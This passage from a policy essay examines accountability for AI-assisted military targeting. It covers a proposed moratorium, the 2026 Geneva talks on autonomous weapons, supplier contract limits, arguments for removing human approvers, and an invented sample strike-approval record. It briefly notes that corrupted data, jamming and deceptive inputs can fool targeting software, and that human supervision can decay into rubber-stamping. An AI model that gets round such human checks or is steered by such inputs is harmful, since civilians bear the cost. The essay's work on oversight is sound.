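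A moratorium would probably reduce the number of targets, which would give officers more time for each one. It would also prevent new errors from AI classifications, but it would not correct old databases, and analysts working by hand would still make mistakes. The phrase "as the basis for" leaves some doubt about how much would have to stop. It clearly covers software that recommends a warehouse as a target, but arguably not a program that only flags an old record for an officer. Banning that program could leave civilians worse off.

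The conditions for ending the moratorium are also hard to measure. No learned system is perfectly predictable or explainable, so somebody would have to decide how predictable and explainable a system must be. A government that wanted to keep the software could declare the conditions met, while campaigners could argue that they never would be. The proposal would be more practical with a maximum error rate, a required test and an independent body to run it.

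### What the Geneva talks would cover

For more than a decade, campaigners have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which attack without anyone having to approve the strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The treaty would not cover software that recommends a target to an officer.

The latest United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva early on Saturday 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement. States started from a report that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 states supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

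States gave the expert group two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a softer verb, reported as "develop" in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* and as "elaborate" by the Associated Press. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called it a "watered-down mandate."

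The forum decides by consensus, which favours states that want less regulation because any one of its 128 members can block an agreement, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. The month before, a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution in which, by the Red Cross committee's count, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. States could take the talks elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

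Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would leave all five failures in place for strikes that a human approves. It could still stop governments from responding to careless approval by removing the human approver. Decision support has begun to get separate attention. Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for informal UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026 and deliberately left autonomous weapons out. The exchanges were not treaty negotiations.

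### Limits in suppliers' contracts

A supplier can also refuse to let armed forces use its software in certain ways, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over Claude. Pentagon officials dismissed the company's safeguards as "woke AI" that obstructed national security, according to cep, a European policy research centre.

According to The Cove, an executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February 2026. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces reportedly used Maven with Claude in the campaign, so ending the contract evidently did not remove the model from military work at once. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's emergency request for a stay on 8 April.

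Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the use of Claude to help choose targets that officers then approved. A contract could do more by requiring the supplier to keep logs, warn users about old data and report known errors. But the supplier has to want those terms, and a government that objects to them can look for another supplier. If the public cannot read the contract, it also has no say in the terms.

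The dispute does show that a force may suddenly have to change models. The Cove suggests that Australia repeat its legal review when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision-support system. This would be worth adding to the Australian rules, as long as the review included new tests.

Compared against the five failures, the proposals look roughly like this:

| Proposal | Wrong data below the threshold | Too many cases | No independent information | No record | Nobody obliged to answer |
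|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister reviews the strike | No | Makes it worse | Rarely | Partly | Mostly |
| Senior sign-off for a use of AI | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Named approver with independent grounds | Mostly | Makes it worse | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Preserved logs | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hourly limit on approvals | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random audit with new images | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
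| Independent investigation with a deadline | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Regular reports to parliament | No | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Moratorium on AI targeting | Partly | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No | No | No | No | No |
| Suppliers' contract limits | Possibly | No | No | Possibly | No |

A government that adopted only three of these rules should probably choose independent grounds, preserved logs and an investigation with a deadline. Together they deal at least partly with every failure except the high number of cases, and requiring independent grounds for each target will also slow a force down.

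### The case for being able to remove the human

Some governments want to move in the other direction. In May 2026 Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces needed to be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because Britain's adversaries would not care about having one. The Financial Times reported his remarks, made after a drone industry summit in Latvia, in *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.

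Carns insisted that this was consistent with British policy and pointed out that some missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Jessica Dorsey told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly banned removing humans from targeting decisions, but that doing so could significantly strain the law governing responsibility and civilian protection. But Britain had told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop weapons that operated without "context-appropriate human involvement". Carns's position is consistent with that statement only if human involvement before launch is enough.

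The case against requiring human approval for every use of force is strong where waiting for approval would mean losing. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second from 60 kilometres away arrives in a minute, and a ship's crew may face several at once. Jamming can also cut the link to a drone, so that its operator cannot approve anything. A force that always required a human decision at the last moment might lose more of its own people, and eventually a war, to an enemy that did not.

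The British government expects the problem to grow. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that the government's strategic defence review warned that Britain's competitors were "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". cep thinks limits on Western forces alone would disadvantage them without bringing the full humanitarian benefit, and wants commitments that each side can verify. Verification would be difficult for decision support, because inspectors can count missile launchers but cannot see from outside whether an officer examined a file or simply clicked on it.

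Speed is a much weaker reason to remove the human from a planned attack on a building, because the building will still be there in an hour. Human Rights Watch also makes the legal argument that a force should not choose a faster method and then use the resulting time pressure to excuse skipping checks. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, some of which the attacker chose.

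An enemy can also exploit a force's reliance on autonomy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns of corrupted data, electronic warfare and inputs designed to fool a program, and notes that software can produce wrong results with high confidence in surroundings unlike those it was trained on. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian interference. The Financial Times reported that one theory within the Latvian military was that jamming had disrupted the drones and they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. The theory is unproven, but an enemy could plausibly redirect a weapon this way when nobody can recall it.

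The same paper argues that merely supervising an autonomous system becomes rubber-stamping under real conditions. This weakens the case for supervision as a safeguard but does not show that removing the supervisor would be better. It could even support Carns in the narrow case where a supervisor cannot intervene in time and only makes the system look controlled.

War on the Rocks agrees that existing human review cannot keep up with AI-enabled targeting, but concludes that armed forces should redesign that review. One proposal is to have a second AI challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This might catch an outdated library entry or a political risk that a tired officer would miss. The second AI would work best with different data from the first, since two programs that rely on the same false record are likely to make the same mistake.

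Others argue that removing people from the decision could save civilians because software makes fewer mistakes. That could well be true of some tasks, since a machine does not panic or get tired. cep replies that no evidence shows AI targeting has reduced civilian casualties in practice, and that the available evidence suggests the opposite. Its case is weakened because it relies partly on the claim that Claude picked the Minab school, which no published finding supports. Even if each strike is more accurate, total deaths can still rise if there are more strikes.

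Random audits would help to settle whether targeting software makes fewer errors than people do. If a force had checked several thousand AI-recommended strikes against independent evidence and found fewer errors than in comparable human targeting, it would have a much better case for giving the software more freedom. A government that refuses to collect this information has a poor basis for claiming that its software is safer.

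Carns's exception and Slotkin's waiver may be compatible. A minister could authorise autonomous attacks in writing for a limited time, in a defined area and against particular types of military equipment. Parliament could then question the minister about that decision. Keeping the exception narrow would be hard once commanders depended on it.

### A specimen approval record

Most of the proposals for human-approved strikes depend on a good record. The sample record below, for the warehouse, combines the draft procedures in The Cove with the other information an inquiry would need. The people and details are invented.

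| Entry | What the record contains | What a later inquiry could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Approver and authority | Colonel J. Marsh, who may approve strikes with fewer than 5 expected civilian deaths | Whom to question, and whether the colonel had the power to decide |
| Software | Version 4.2, installed nine days earlier; the official who approved it for targeting | Whether this version passed its tests, and who accepted its risks |
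| Recommendation as displayed | "Weapons store", score 0.87, fourth of 60 targets | What the colonel actually saw |
| Data behind it | Three days of drone video of the road; a library entry two years old; no view inside | Whether the score rested on weak or old evidence |
| Warnings | "Library entry over 12 months old", dismissed by Captain L. Osei at 02:04 | Who knew of a risk, and whether the colonel was told |
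| Other explanations | Displaced families reported in the district; nobody checked | Whether staff had a specific reason to suspect a shelter |
| Independent grounds | None | Whether anyone verified the target without relying on the software's data |
| Expected civilian deaths | 0, from the standard table for warehouses at night | Whether the estimate came from observation or an assumption |
| Legal advice | Lawful if the building is a weapons store; adviser asked for a view inside | Whether the advice depended on an unverified fact |
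| Time and workload | Opened at 02:00, approved at 02:10; eleventh approval of the shift | Whether the colonel had a realistic chance to check |
| Decision and reasons | Approved; "traffic matches other stores" | Whether the colonel added any judgement to the recommendation |
| Review after the strike | Named investigator outside the chain of command; report due in 90 days | Who must establish the facts, and by when |

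The entry for independent grounds could prevent the strike if the rules required Colonel Marsh to have such grounds before approving it. Someone would then have to obtain them, perhaps by sending a drone to look through the door. If the rules only required the colonel to fill in the form, he or she could truthfully write "none" and the strike could go ahead.

The record would also help an inquiry assign blame more fairly. Captain Osei dismissed a warning, but the inquiry would need to know whether the same warning appeared on most files. The legal adviser asked for a view inside, so someone would have to explain why the strike went ahead without one. If version 4.2 had never passed its tests, much of the responsibility would shift to the official who let it into service, and perhaps to the minister who allowed updates without new approval.

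Officers could respond by writing cautious standard phrases, especially if the record might end their careers. The software should therefore save its version, display, warnings and times automatically, in a form the unit cannot edit. Staff would write only the other explanations, the independent grounds, the legal advice and the reasons for the decision. If this took two minutes per strike, 1,000 strikes would take about 33 hours of staff time. An auditor outside the ministry should receive a copy when the officer approves the strike, so that a later inquiry need not rely on the ministry to find it.
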